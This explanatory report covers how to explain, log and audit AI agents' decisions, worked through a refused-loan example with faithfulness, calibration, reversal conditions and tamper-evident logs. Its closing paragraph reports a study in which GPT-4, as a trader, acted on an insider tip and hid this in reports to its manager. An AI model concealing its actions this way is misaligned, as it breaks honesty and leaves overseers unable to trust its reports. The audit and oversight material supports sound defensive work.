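# Explaining an AI Agent's Decisions: Structured Explanations, Calibrated Confidence and Checks of Faithfulness

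## What it means to explain the action of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, calling tools (databases, search engines, payment systems, other programs) and acting on what they return. Explaining an agent's action means saying why the agent took it. Until recently, researchers in explainable AI worked mostly on systems that turn a fixed set of inputs into a single prediction. Agents plan, look things up, revise their plans and act, so an explanation of their behaviour has to cover all of these steps.

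The word "agent" has no settled definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own steps and use of tools. It is easier to distinguish an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only those that break a goal into subgoals and use tools to change their surroundings rather than merely converse. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the example of an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks exchange rates and transport routes, buys the tickets and forwards the itinerary.

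An AI agent works in a loop. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) represents a single step as $y = a(C)$, where an action $a$, applied to the context $C$ (all the input available to the model), yields an output $y$. An ordinary call to a language model ends there, but an agent adds $y$ to $C$ and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition, so any error at step three becomes part of the input at step four.

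### A refused loan

For example, a lender's agent reviews an application for a €12,000 loan. The applicant states an income of €2,600 a month from two jobs, but the agent's income tool returns €1,900, from one employer only. The applicant already pays €520 a month on existing debts, and the new loan would add €310. The lender caps total debt payments at 40% of income. The agent computes 830/1,900 = 43.7%, refuses the loan and reports 85% confidence.

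| | On the stated income | On the tool's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,600 (two jobs) | €1,900 (one employer) |
| Debts plus new instalment | €830 | €830 |
| Share of income | 31.9% | 43.7% |
| Against the 40% limit | passes | fails |

Nothing crashed in this run, and the division is correct. The outcome depends entirely on which income figure the agent used. We can't tell from the run whether the second job exists, because the tool may have missed it or the applicant may have made it up.

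### Record, explanation and justification

The trace is the time-ordered log of one run. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts its entries into five types: the user's messages, the model's written thoughts, tool calls, observations (what the tools returned), and memories retrieved from earlier sessions. In the loan example, the trace would contain the instructions with the 40% limit, the application with its €2,600, the call to the income tool, the €1,900 it returned, the division, and the refusal with its 85%. An execution record also includes who authorised the run, which versions ran, which data the agent read and which humans approved what.

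A complete record can still fail to show why an agent made a decision. This one contains both income figures, some entries apart, but nothing in it shows that the difference between them mattered. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned in January 2026 that understanding the reasoning behind an agent's actions may require "an intensive investigation of logs". An explanation spares the reader that investigation by identifying the entries that affected the decision and how they affected it. In this case, the agent used €1,900, a figure that covered one employer, and the loan would have passed on the stated €2,600.

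Whether the refusal was *right* is a matter of justification. Philosophers have an old version of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and which guide her. Derek Parfit shows how they come apart with a man who jumps into a canal on a false belief. He has a motivating reason and no good one. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he also has an excellent reason not to jump, which plays no part in what he does. The applicant's second job, if it is real, is like the ice: a reason against refusing that had no influence on the refusal. (None of this requires an agent to have beliefs. The counterpart of a motivating reason is whatever in the run actually produced the action.)

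Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision all depend more on understanding why the decision is correct than on seeing how the algorithm works. That is plausible for an applicant, but such a justification doesn't help someone who has to repair the system, because one can write a decent justification for a decision without knowing how the system reached it.

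### Faithful or plausible, calibrated or accurate

An explanation can be plausible and true without being faithful, which means reporting what actually caused the action. Suppose a guest arrives an hour late to dinner and explains that the traffic was terrible. It was, and everybody believes him, but he would have been late even on empty roads because he had forgotten the invitation until a friend called.

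Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness its current form for language technology. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They worry that a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also reject asking people which explanations look faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words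 when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to spot the errors, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided.

They expected no method to be perfectly faithful and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. That degree is still hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers can only test faithfulness through proxies, each of which relies on its own assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

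An agent's explanation is trace-faithful if it matches the trace entry by entry, which is a weaker property but much easier to check. "The tool returned €1,900, the ratio came to 43.7%, the limit is 40%" is trace-faithful in this sense, but it could still misdescribe what went on inside the model. Something else in the application may have already tipped the model towards refusal, so that it would have found a reason to refuse even if the tool had returned €2,600. This possibility cannot be ruled out from the trace alone.

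The confidence figure raises a separate problem, which is calibration. Confidence figures are calibrated when they match success rates: of the cases given 80%, about 80% succeed. This is different from accuracy. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says every morning that the day will certainly be dry is right 90% of the time, but she is not calibrated, because she claims 100%. A colleague with the harder job of forecasting ten days ahead is right only 60% of the time, yet he is better calibrated because he puts 60% on each forecast.

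One refusal cannot show whether 85% was a good figure. Checking it requires counting how many of a large number of decisions made at around 85% confidence held up. It is also unclear what the agent's 85% covers. Given an income of €1,900, the loan certainly fails the limit. If the 85% refers to what the applicant really earns, it looks rather high for an agent with two conflicting income figures. The ICO lists confidently expressed wrong answers among the faults that agents may inherit from the language models inside them.

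### Three people ask about the same refusal

The applicant wants to know why the agent turned them down when they earn enough, and what they can do about it. An answer that mentions only "insufficient income" is true to the trace but nearly useless, because it omits the one fact the applicant could correct, which is that an employer is missing from the income figure. Schmude (2025) distinguishes explainability, which helps people understand a decision, from contestability, which lets them challenge and appeal it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that to contest a decision, people need its rationale as well as transparency about the system. In this case, the rationale should include the 40% rule, the income the agent applied it to, and the missing employer.

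The lender's internal auditor wants to know at which step €1,900 replaced €2,600, and whether the agent should have stopped there. This breaks down into smaller questions, because different parts of an action can rest on different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The choice to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, whereas the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. In the loan case, the limit comes from the lender's instructions and the income from a tool. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 1,396 such audit questions. Their best system, which sees only the trace and not the inside of the acting model, found the right source entry 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for the strongest large model they compared.

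A regulator cares less about this applicant than about everyone in the same position. It wants to know whether the agent leaves out the second job of every applicant who has one, and whether the lender could show that it would notice. The regulator can't determine either from a single trace, however good the attached explanation, and needs comparable records from many runs. What the law requires the lender to keep and disclose is a separate question.

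### Why rankings of input features do not carry over

The standard tools of explainable AI address a narrower problem. A conventional credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of features, such as income, debts and instalment, and returns one score. SHAP, the best-known method, gives each feature a share of the score equal to the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for inputs close to the case being explained, then uses the simple model's weights as the explanation.

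Applied to the loan, this approach compares the applicant with the same applicant at an income of €2,600. Debts and instalment are the same in both cases, so it attributes the whole 11.8-percentage-point rise in the ratio to income. That is correct, but it does not show that the income figure the agent used came from a tool that had data from only one employer, or that the agent already had a different figure and went on without reconciling the two.

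A scoring model receives income as an input, whereas the €1,900 in the agent's run is there because the agent chose to call a tool and then relied on the result. Removing that entry could change what the agent does next, as it might ask for payslips, try another tool or give up. The outcome would therefore not come from the same calculation with one input missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that with language models one must first decide what counts as the prediction (a word, a whole answer, its correctness) and what counts as a feature (a word, a sentence, a document). With agents, there may also be a long gap between an action and its source. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which annotates more than 1,300 runs with the entry most responsible for a given action, notes that many intermediate steps can separate the two.

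*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) adapts one of the older methods, Shapley values, to agents by treating each tool as a feature. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools, measures how much the answer changes from the original, and computes each tool's Shapley share from those changes. With eight tools, this takes about 130 calls instead of the 256 needed to test every subset. The method works well on simple queries, where removing the top-ranked tool lowered similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the bottom-ranked tool. But it scores the tools and ignores the order in which the agent calls them. For the loan, it would presumably rank the income tool near the top, which was already clear.

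Qian and colleagues keep the order. They replay the run to the model one entry at a time and record how likely the final action $a$ becomes after each:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

An entry with a large gain $g_i$ is a candidate for what drove the action. In Qian and colleagues' motivating example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund, because its memory holds past refunds that earned high ratings. The run contains no error, so tools that look for the decisive step in a *failed* run do not apply. The loan refusal is the same kind of case. However, the evidence for the method is thin, since it comes from eight runs that Qian and colleagues constructed themselves, all with one model. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a lender renting a model from a provider may not get.

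### "From Features to Actions"

The most direct comparison of the two approaches is *From Features to Actions* (February 2026), by Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues. They began with a static setting, training two small classifiers to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT. They then changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the most important words kept their rank. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 an unrelated one, a logistic regression on word frequencies scored 0.86 and a small neural network 0.61. Only the 0.86 appears in the abstract. Both scores measure only how stable the ranking is, so a method that gave the same wrong ranking every time would score 1.

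For the agentic setting, they collected traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks (TAU-bench Airline) and 33 web-research tasks (AssistantBench), run with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, both well behind current models. GPT-5 read each trace without access to the outcome and marked violations under six headings, such as choosing the wrong tool or failing to recover from an error. One heading, state tracking, covered whether the agent kept a consistent picture of the facts throughout the run. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, 2.7 times as often. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

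This is suggestive, and the loan agent, which had two incomes in its context and did not try to reconcile them, looks like a clear example. But the airline ratio of 2.7 deserves little weight. It is the largest finite ratio among the twelve that the paper reports, and it rests on sixteen runs flagged by a single model judge. There is also some doubt about which runs count as failures, because the airline percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, while the paper's own results table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. On the web-research tasks the ratio was 0.9, although two successes are too few for almost any ratio to mean much. The design is also correlational, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge, and a run that goes wrong for some other reason may well leave a muddled state behind it.

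The experiment is also weaker evidence that feature attribution fails on agents than the abstract suggests. Chaduvula and colleagues applied SHAP only to a small regression that predicts success from the six flags, not to an agent's run. It produced a sensible overall ranking but, unsurprisingly, did not diagnose any particular run. There are good reasons not to carry feature rankings over to agents, but they come from the argument about what such rankings leave out.

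Their practical proposal, which does not depend on the 2.7, is to package every explanation with the evidence it rests on and some check of its reliability. For the refused loan, the package could contain a sentence giving the reason, the tool's output showing a single employer, and the result of running the case again at €2,600.

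## What an explanation should contain

What an explanation should contain depends on what people ask about the decision. Social scientists have written several hundred articles on how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys this literature for AI researchers, most of whom Miller believed were unaware of it.

### Why this rather than that

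Miller's first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected, which Miller calls the foil. They often don't state the foil, and different foils need different answers. The loan applicant asks why the agent refused the loan rather than approved it, and the answer is that the payments came to 43.7% of the income figure the agent used, above the 40% limit. An auditor may ask why the agent refused the loan rather than asked for payslips. The ratio doesn't answer that question, because the agent could have asked for payslips at any ratio.

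Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than a bare "why". *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that one needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not the event's other causes. But *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks traditional theories could accommodate the contrast anyway. Even if Ruben is right, this matters little for the lender, because the applicant is asking why the application was denied rather than approved.

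Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead select a few causes, with some bias. Statistical generalisations don't satisfy them without a causal explanation, so "we refuse most applicants with your profile" would be a poor answer even if it were true. Explanation is also social, in that a good one depends on what the listener already knows. The applicant knows about both jobs but doesn't know that the lender's tool returned only one, so the explanation should include that.

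Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what people ask about context-aware applications, which are programs that react to their surroundings, such as the user's location. They found a wider range of questions than earlier systems supported, and built a toolkit that generates answers to eight types, including what, why, why not and how to. In an earlier experiment, they and Daniel Avrahami compared several types and found that answers to "why" and "why not" improved people's understanding of the system most, while "what if" and "how to" added little to understanding or trust. That ranking probably doesn't carry over to an applicant who has just been refused a loan and is likely to care most about "how do I get the loan?" For this applicant, the answer to "why" is the 40% rule, and the answer to "why not" is the missing employer. The answer to "what if you had counted my second job?" is 31.9%, which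 passes.

Older kinds of agent made some of these questions fairly easy to answer. In belief-desire-intention agents, programmers store goals and beliefs as explicit data, so an explanation can give the goal that an action served and the belief that triggered it. For example, the explanation might be that a robot turned left because it was looking for survivors and its map showed the right-hand corridor as blocked. Planning software can answer "why not the other route?" by making a second plan that includes that route and comparing the quality of the two plans. A language-model agent has no such store of goals and beliefs. Its goal is written in ordinary prose in a prompt, which the model may interpret differently from the person who wrote it.

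### Six types of explanation

The best-known British framework is the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance for organisations that use AI to make or support decisions about people. One chapter, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, sets out six types of explanation. Applied to the loan, they come out roughly as follows:

- Rationale: the reasons for the decision in plain language. Here, payments of 43.7% against a limit of 40%.
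- Responsibility: who develops and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- Data: which data went into the decision and where they came from. Here, €1,900 from a tool that returned one employer.
- Fairness: what the lender does to avoid bias, and whether similar people got the same result. Here, whether other applicants with two jobs also lose one of them.
- Safety and performance: how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is. Here, among other things, how often the income tool misses an employer.
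- Impact: what the decision means for the applicant and for society, including what change would have led to a different outcome.

The ICO splits each type of explanation into a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and governs the system, and an outcome-based part, about the particular decision, though it acknowledges that responsibility is strictly all process. The data explanation matters most for this refusal. An applicant who received only the rationale could check the division and would find it correct. The ICO notes that a data explanation lets people object that the system left out relevant data, which is this applicant's complaint.

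The six types of explanation still stand, but they may soon change. The guidance that sets them out is good practice, not a statutory code, and is under review following the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (ICO, *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*). Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026). On 30 September 2026, a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions (UK government, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Eight days later, the regulator opened a call for evidence on AI agents that still lists the explanation guidance among the texts it builds on (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). In mid-November,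 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What an agent adds

The six types fit a system that is given its inputs. An agent also makes choices as it works, and a reader may need to know about them.

An explanation should put the goal as the agent understood it next to the instruction as the lender wrote it. The agent could have understood its job as applying the 40% limit to whatever income the tool returned, or as finding out whether this applicant can afford this loan. A refusal at €1,900 is reasonable under the first interpretation but hasty under the second. The explanation should also state the limits of the agent's authority, including whether it may refuse a loan or only recommend a refusal, and whether it may write to applicants for documents. If it had no permission to ask for payslips, the fault lies with whoever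 set it up.

The explanation should also list the options the agent rejected, most obviously approval. The agent might also have asked for payslips, tried another tool or passed the case to an employee, but nothing in the trace shows that it considered any of these. A truthful explanation would list them as never considered. This element is more prone to invention than most, because a language model asked afterwards for its rejected options can easily write a sensible list, and the reader will believe the agent weighed options it never considered.

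The list of evidence used is short: debts of €520, an instalment of €310 and the €1,900 from the tool. Evidence sought but not found needs more careful reporting. "No second employer on record" sounds like the result of a search, but the agent called one tool, got one employer back and went on. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a useful convention that requires every completion report to name what the agent did *not* verify. For the loan, the report would list the second job as unverified.

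The main assumption was that the tool's figure covered the applicant's whole income. The rest is arithmetic, so this assumption is the first thing to check if the refusal is wrong. The trace shows no departures from instructions, since the agent applied the limit as written. It also shows no human approval. An explanation should report both items even when the answer is "none", because an auditor can check a stated "none" but not a blank.

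What remains uncertain is whether the second job exists, and the explanation should also state whether the agent's 85% refers to that or merely to the ratio. The last element is what would reverse the decision. With payments of €830 and a limit of 40%, the break-even income is

$$\frac{830}{0.40} = 2{,}075$$

euros a month, which is €175 more than the tool returned. The applicant's stated income exceeds the tool's figure by €700. So the second job need not pay anything like what the applicant claims for the refusal to be wrong under the lender's own rule; a quarter of it would do. That is why the missing employer is the gap that matters.

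### The reversal condition

In October 2026 Lumbroso proposed making this last element compulsory. Under this proposal, every consequential choice delegated to an agent should come with its reversal condition, which is what would have made the choice go the other way, in a form that a third party can test.

His argument starts from human oversight. A supervisor who only approves or rejects an agent's output can do so without understanding it. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the content. An agent's summary can sound like an explanation but serve only to secure approval. For example, if an agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, a reviewer can't tell from that sentence whether it is an accurate account or just a way to head off questions. If the agent adds that the older version still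 referred to a component that someone had since removed, the reviewer can check that claim. The claim could also be false, but a check could reveal that.

A condition is little use by itself, so Lumbroso places it in a record with five parts: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence with its grounds, and the "falsifier", which is the evidence or change that would lead to a different recommendation. People and models tend to fill in the falsifier wrongly. Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from live use in his own practice, and all ten gave the consequence of being wrong instead of the condition. In the loan example, such a falsifier would be "if this refusal is wrong, the lender loses a customer". This may be true, but nobody can use it to predict when the agent would have approved the loan.

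A proper condition lets a reader predict how the agent would choose if the facts were different, and Lumbroso describes a way to test this. A second reader sees only the record and predicts whether changing some fact in the task would change the choice. The agent's model then does the original task afresh, with and without the change, but without the record. For the loan, a reader who knows the €2,075 condition would predict approval if the tool had also returned a second job paying €200 a month (a ratio of 39.5%), refusal if the job paid €150 (40.5%), and refusal if only the applicant's phone number differed. If the agent refused at €200 too, the record may have left out a reason, or the model may be unstable. Lumbroso therefore treats a mismatch as grounds to investigate, not as proof that the record is wrong.

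Lumbroso has not run the test on any case, and his supporting examples come from his own projects. In one public example, a draft record for a disk-cleaning tool he maintains contained a recommendation to switch off one of the default settings. A collaborator checked the code and found that the setting had been off by default since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation but left the mistake in the record. The recommendation could be checked because the draft gave the basis for it. Whether such records improve oversight in general is an open question.

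The loan is also an unusually easy case, because the lender's rule has a single threshold, yet it still has several reversal conditions. At an income of €1,900 the limit allows payments of €760, so the loan would also have passed with an instalment of €240 instead of €310, or with existing debts of €450 instead of €520. An explanation that gave only the smaller instalment would be true, but the applicant might borrow less and never learn that half of their employment was missing from the file. When there are several reversal conditions, the explanation should give priority to the one that concerns a disputed or unchecked fact.

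### Who needs which elements

| Element | Applicant | Internal auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Not needed | Yes, next to the lender's instruction | For a sample of runs |
| Authority and limits | The 40% rule | All permissions in force during the run | Who set them, and on what grounds |
| Options rejected | Whether they can still send payslips | Yes, including those never considered | How often the agent refers a case instead of refusing |
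| Evidence used | €1,900, from one employer | The trace entry behind each figure | Data sources and their known gaps |
| Evidence sought but not found | The second employer is missing | That the agent did not search further | How many applicants have an employer missing |
| Assumptions | That €1,900 was their whole income | The step at which the agent relied on this | Whether it holds across applicants |
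| Departures from instructions | Only if one affected the result | All, or an explicit "none" | How often, and how serious |
| Human approvals | Whether a person looked at the case | Who approved what, and what they saw | How often reviewers overturn the agent |
| Remaining uncertainty | That the second job is unconfirmed | What the 85% refers to | Whether such figures match results |
| Reversal condition | Income of €2,075 a month | The same, with a rerun to test it | Whether the same condition applies to everyone |
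| Route to human review | Yes, with a contact | That the case reached the right person | That the route exists and works |

The auditor needs nearly everything about one run, while the regulator needs records of many runs, with no undisclosed edits. The UK ICO's October call for evidence covers tamper-evident logs and a six-part identifier for each agent (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

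The regulator would need more than totals, however. Lumbroso discusses felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a ticked box recommending some low-risk offenders for alternative punishment. Judges could follow or ignore the box without giving a reason, because the guidelines treated both as equally compliant. Stevenson and Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than they gave White defendants. They could measure the gap, but nobody had required judges to record the grounds for their choices. (Lumbroso adds that the study does not show that written reasons would have narrowed the gap.) A regulator who found that the lender's agent refuses people with two jobs unusually often would have the same difficulty explaining the pattern if the individual records lacked assumptions and reversal conditions.

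### Completeness against usability

An explanation that filled in every row of the table would run to pages, and Miller's findings suggest that few applicants would want it. The ICO accepts that a person may not need all six types of explanation. In its 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions, it also tells organisations not to use "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

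The argument for completeness is that whoever shortens an explanation also decides what the reader will not find out. A lender, for example, has an interest in writing "insufficient income" rather than "our tool found only one of your employers". But a long explanation can hide things too, since even a careful reader could miss the detail about employers in the fifth of eleven fields. Long forms also need someone to check the entries, and Lumbroso points out that his own is only "a stamp with more boxes" when nobody does.

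The lender can avoid most of this conflict by keeping every element on file and using a fixed rule to choose what goes in the letter. A reasonable rule is to include the main reason, and any assumption or gap that would reverse the decision if somebody corrected it. For this loan it produces something like:

> We counted an income of €1,900 a month from one employer. Your debt payments with this loan would be 43.7% of that, and our limit is 40%. You told us about a second job, but we did not find it in our check. If you can show a total income of at least €2,075 a month, the loan would be within the limit. You can contact the lending team to send us payslips or ask for a review by a person.

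That is about seventy words, and its only assurance is that the loan would meet the limit, because the trace contains no evidence about any other checks. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers take in even this much.

### Explanations that people can act on

The letter is useful because the applicant can act on it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this quality, which it calls actionability, deserves much more attention in judging self-explanations, the accounts that a model writes of its own decisions. Actionability is how far an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action.

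Herrewijnen and colleagues base their case partly on doubts about measuring faithfulness. A model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, without separate access to how it reached that answer, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. The usual tests alter the input and check whether the output changes, but a language model may change its answer over a missing comma, or keep predicting a sentiment after the tester has removed every word that expressed it. Herrewijnen and colleagues think researchers can measure whether an explanation helps a doctor decide well, though that is hard too.

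The argument works best where a person has yet to decide. In one of their examples, a model sets out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaves the choice to the doctor. The doctor can judge the arguments on their merits, so how the model came to write them matters little. The loan applicant is in a different position, because the agent has already decided and the applicant wants to change the result. Suppose the agent's self-explanation cites the missing employer, but the applicant's postcode is what tipped the model towards refusal. The applicant wastes time collecting payslips from the second job and applying again, and the agent refuses again because the postcode hasn't changed.

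Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and they present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. But if safe action depends on faithfulness, and current tests cannot establish faithfulness, it is hard to tell which actionable explanations are safe to act on. They recommend constrained formats and a verification step, but this is an opinion paper and they have not tried either.

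Before sending the letter, the lender could partly verify its advice by rerunning the loan application several times with a second employer and a total income of €2,100. If the agent keeps refusing, the advice about payslips is wrong and the lender should not send the letter. If the agent approves, the advice is probably sound, though the reruns cannot show everything that influenced the first refusal.

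## The execution record and what internal auditors do with it

To test its letter by rerunning the application, the lender needs the original application, the instructions, the tool's answer and the version of the model. Its systems must save these during the run because the lender can't record them afterwards, though it can rewrite a poor explanation at any time.

Suppose the applicant complains in March about a refusal in January, and the income tool's provider has added the second employer in the meantime. An auditor who calls the tool again gets €2,600 and may conclude that the agent ignored a correct figure. Only the stored answer shows that the tool returned €1,900 in January.

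### What to save during the run

| What to save | In the loan run | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with source and time | The application, stating €2,600 | Whether the agent had the higher figure when it decided |
| Tool calls and results | The query to the income tool and the €1,900 it returned | Whether the query or the tool left out an employer |
| Retrieved documents | None; the 40% limit came from the instructions | Which edition of a policy the agent read |
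| Memory reads and writes | None | Whether an old figure influenced this run, or this figure a later one |
| Versions of model, prompt and tools | Those running in January | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Identity and authorisation | Which agent ran, for whom, with what permissions | Whether it could refuse a loan or ask for payslips |
| Human approvals and overrides | None | Whether anybody looked at the case |
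| Retries and errors | One call, no error | Whether the tool timed out before it found the second employer |

Versions are easy to overlook. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of research on language-model trading agents, points out that vendors update the models they host. The configuration a firm tested may therefore not be the one that made the decision.

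### Spans and provenance links

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do, already gives software engineers a common format for much of this. It stores a run as spans. Each span records one operation, with its start time, end time and named attributes, and can contain other spans. An event marks a single moment, such as an error. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the loan run would be one `invoke_agent` span containing three others: a model call (`chat`) that requests the income tool, the tool call (`execute_tool`), and a second model call that ends in the refusal.

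The conventions have attributes for the agent's version, the model the lender requested, the model that responded, the sampling settings and the type of any error, but the attributes that hold the instructions and messages are opt-in. Both income figures reach the model in messages, so a lender that kept the defaults could see how many tokens the model read but not the figures themselves, €2,600 and €1,900. The default is understandable, since messages are full of personal data. The conventions still have "Development" status, so the field names may change.

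Nested spans show the order of operations but not which piece of data came from which. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model, a general standard from 2013, covers this. It has entities (things such as a figure or a letter), activities (things that happen, such as a lookup) and responsible parties, which may be people, organisations or software. Typed links connect them. For the loan, the main links would be:

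```
income lookup    used               applicant's details
€1,900           wasGeneratedBy     income lookup
loan decision    used               €1,900, 40% limit
refusal          wasDerivedFrom     €1,900
loan decision    wasAssociatedWith  loan agent
loan agent       actedOnBehalfOf    lender
```

Ren and colleagues use similar links for trading agents and mark each one as observed, declared or inferred. Here, the logging software can observe that the tool returned €1,900, but not that the decision relied on this figure rather than on the €2,600 in the same context. An auditor infers that from the arithmetic, because 830/1,900 gives the 43.7% in the refusal.

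### Making tampering detectable

A detailed log is of little use to an auditor if someone at the lender can edit it undetected. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, calls for logs in which an outsider can detect any alteration, and lists hash chaining as one way to do this.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same hash. The chain works as follows:

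1. The logging software hashes the first entry, $e_1$, to get $h_1$.
2. It joins $h_1$ to the text of the second entry and hashes the two together. It does the same for every later entry, so that $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$.
3. At intervals, it sends the latest hash to somebody the lender doesn't control, such as an external auditor or a public log that accepts only additions.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the first entry onwards and compares the last one with the outside copy.

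In the loan trace, the tool's answer is the fourth of six entries. If an employee changes "one employer" to "two employers", the stored $h_4$ no longer matches the entry. The employee could recompute $h_4$, $h_5$ and $h_6$ to make the log consistent again, but $h_6$ would then differ from the outside copy. Without that copy, the chain proves very little, because whoever holds the log can recompute the whole chain.

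Hashing also protects only what went into the log. The chain preserves false entries along with true ones, and it can't reveal an action that the software never logged. The agent should therefore not write its own record. Ren and colleagues treat any record that the agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed it is.

### What a complete log still leaves out

Some providers hide the reasoning text that their models write before answering. FINOS gives OpenAI's reasoning models as an example and accepts that firms using them can't capture the full reasoning, however much they spend.

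An auditor can't count on replaying a decision exactly either. A language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different outputs. A lender can record the seed of the random draw, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing it only makes the same result more likely. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment by Raffi Khatchadourian, who repeatedly gave agents the same inputs in three financial tasks, for more than 4,700 runs in total. Frontier models repeated themselves 50–96% of the time. Smaller models were almost perfectly repeatable but right only 20–42% of the time.

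Suppose the auditor reruns the application once, with the stored €1,900, and the agent approves the loan. The difference could come from chance, a model update or an input missing from the log. Twenty reruns would be more informative, and the auditor should report the split (say, 18 refusals and two approvals) instead of just "reproduced" or "not reproduced".

A log may also not show where a fault began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a test of whether agent logs are sufficient for diagnosis, classes a case as unanswerable when the visible log fits several possible origins. Ren and colleagues report that, on this benchmark, logs in today's formats were far better for detecting a failure than for locating its origin. If the lender had stored the tool's answer but not the query, the employer could be missing because the tool's data had a gap or because the query named only one employer. Storing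 the query would show which. But no log of the original run can show whether the model would have approved the loan at €2,600, which requires a rerun with the figure changed.

### Reconstructing one decision

The auditor who takes up the complaint works backwards from the refusal. It was based on the ratio of 43.7%, which was calculated from the €1,900, which came from a tool result that lists one employer. The auditor repeats the division, finds the 40% limit in the instructions, compares the agent's permissions with what it did, and notes that nobody approved the refusal. None of these checks reveals a problem. Following the links backwards doesn't lead to the €2,600, because the decision didn't use it. To find it, the auditor also has to read the inputs and look for anything relevant that the agent left out.

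Ren and colleagues rank the resulting evidence as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest: the agent's own account, internal records, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model itself, and confirmation from outside the firm. The agent's 85% is part of its own account, and the €1,900 comes from an internal record. That record shows that the tool returned the figure, but not that the applicant earns it. Only outside confirmation, such as a payslip from the second employer, can settle whether the job exists.

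On this ranking, an agent's narrative is "a claim to test, not a record". One of the studies behind the principle put GPT-4 in the role of a trader under pressure and gave it an insider's tip. GPT-4 acted on the tip most of the time, and its reports to its manager usually concealed this. An auditor who relied on those reports would have accepted a false account, even though the tip was in the stored messages.

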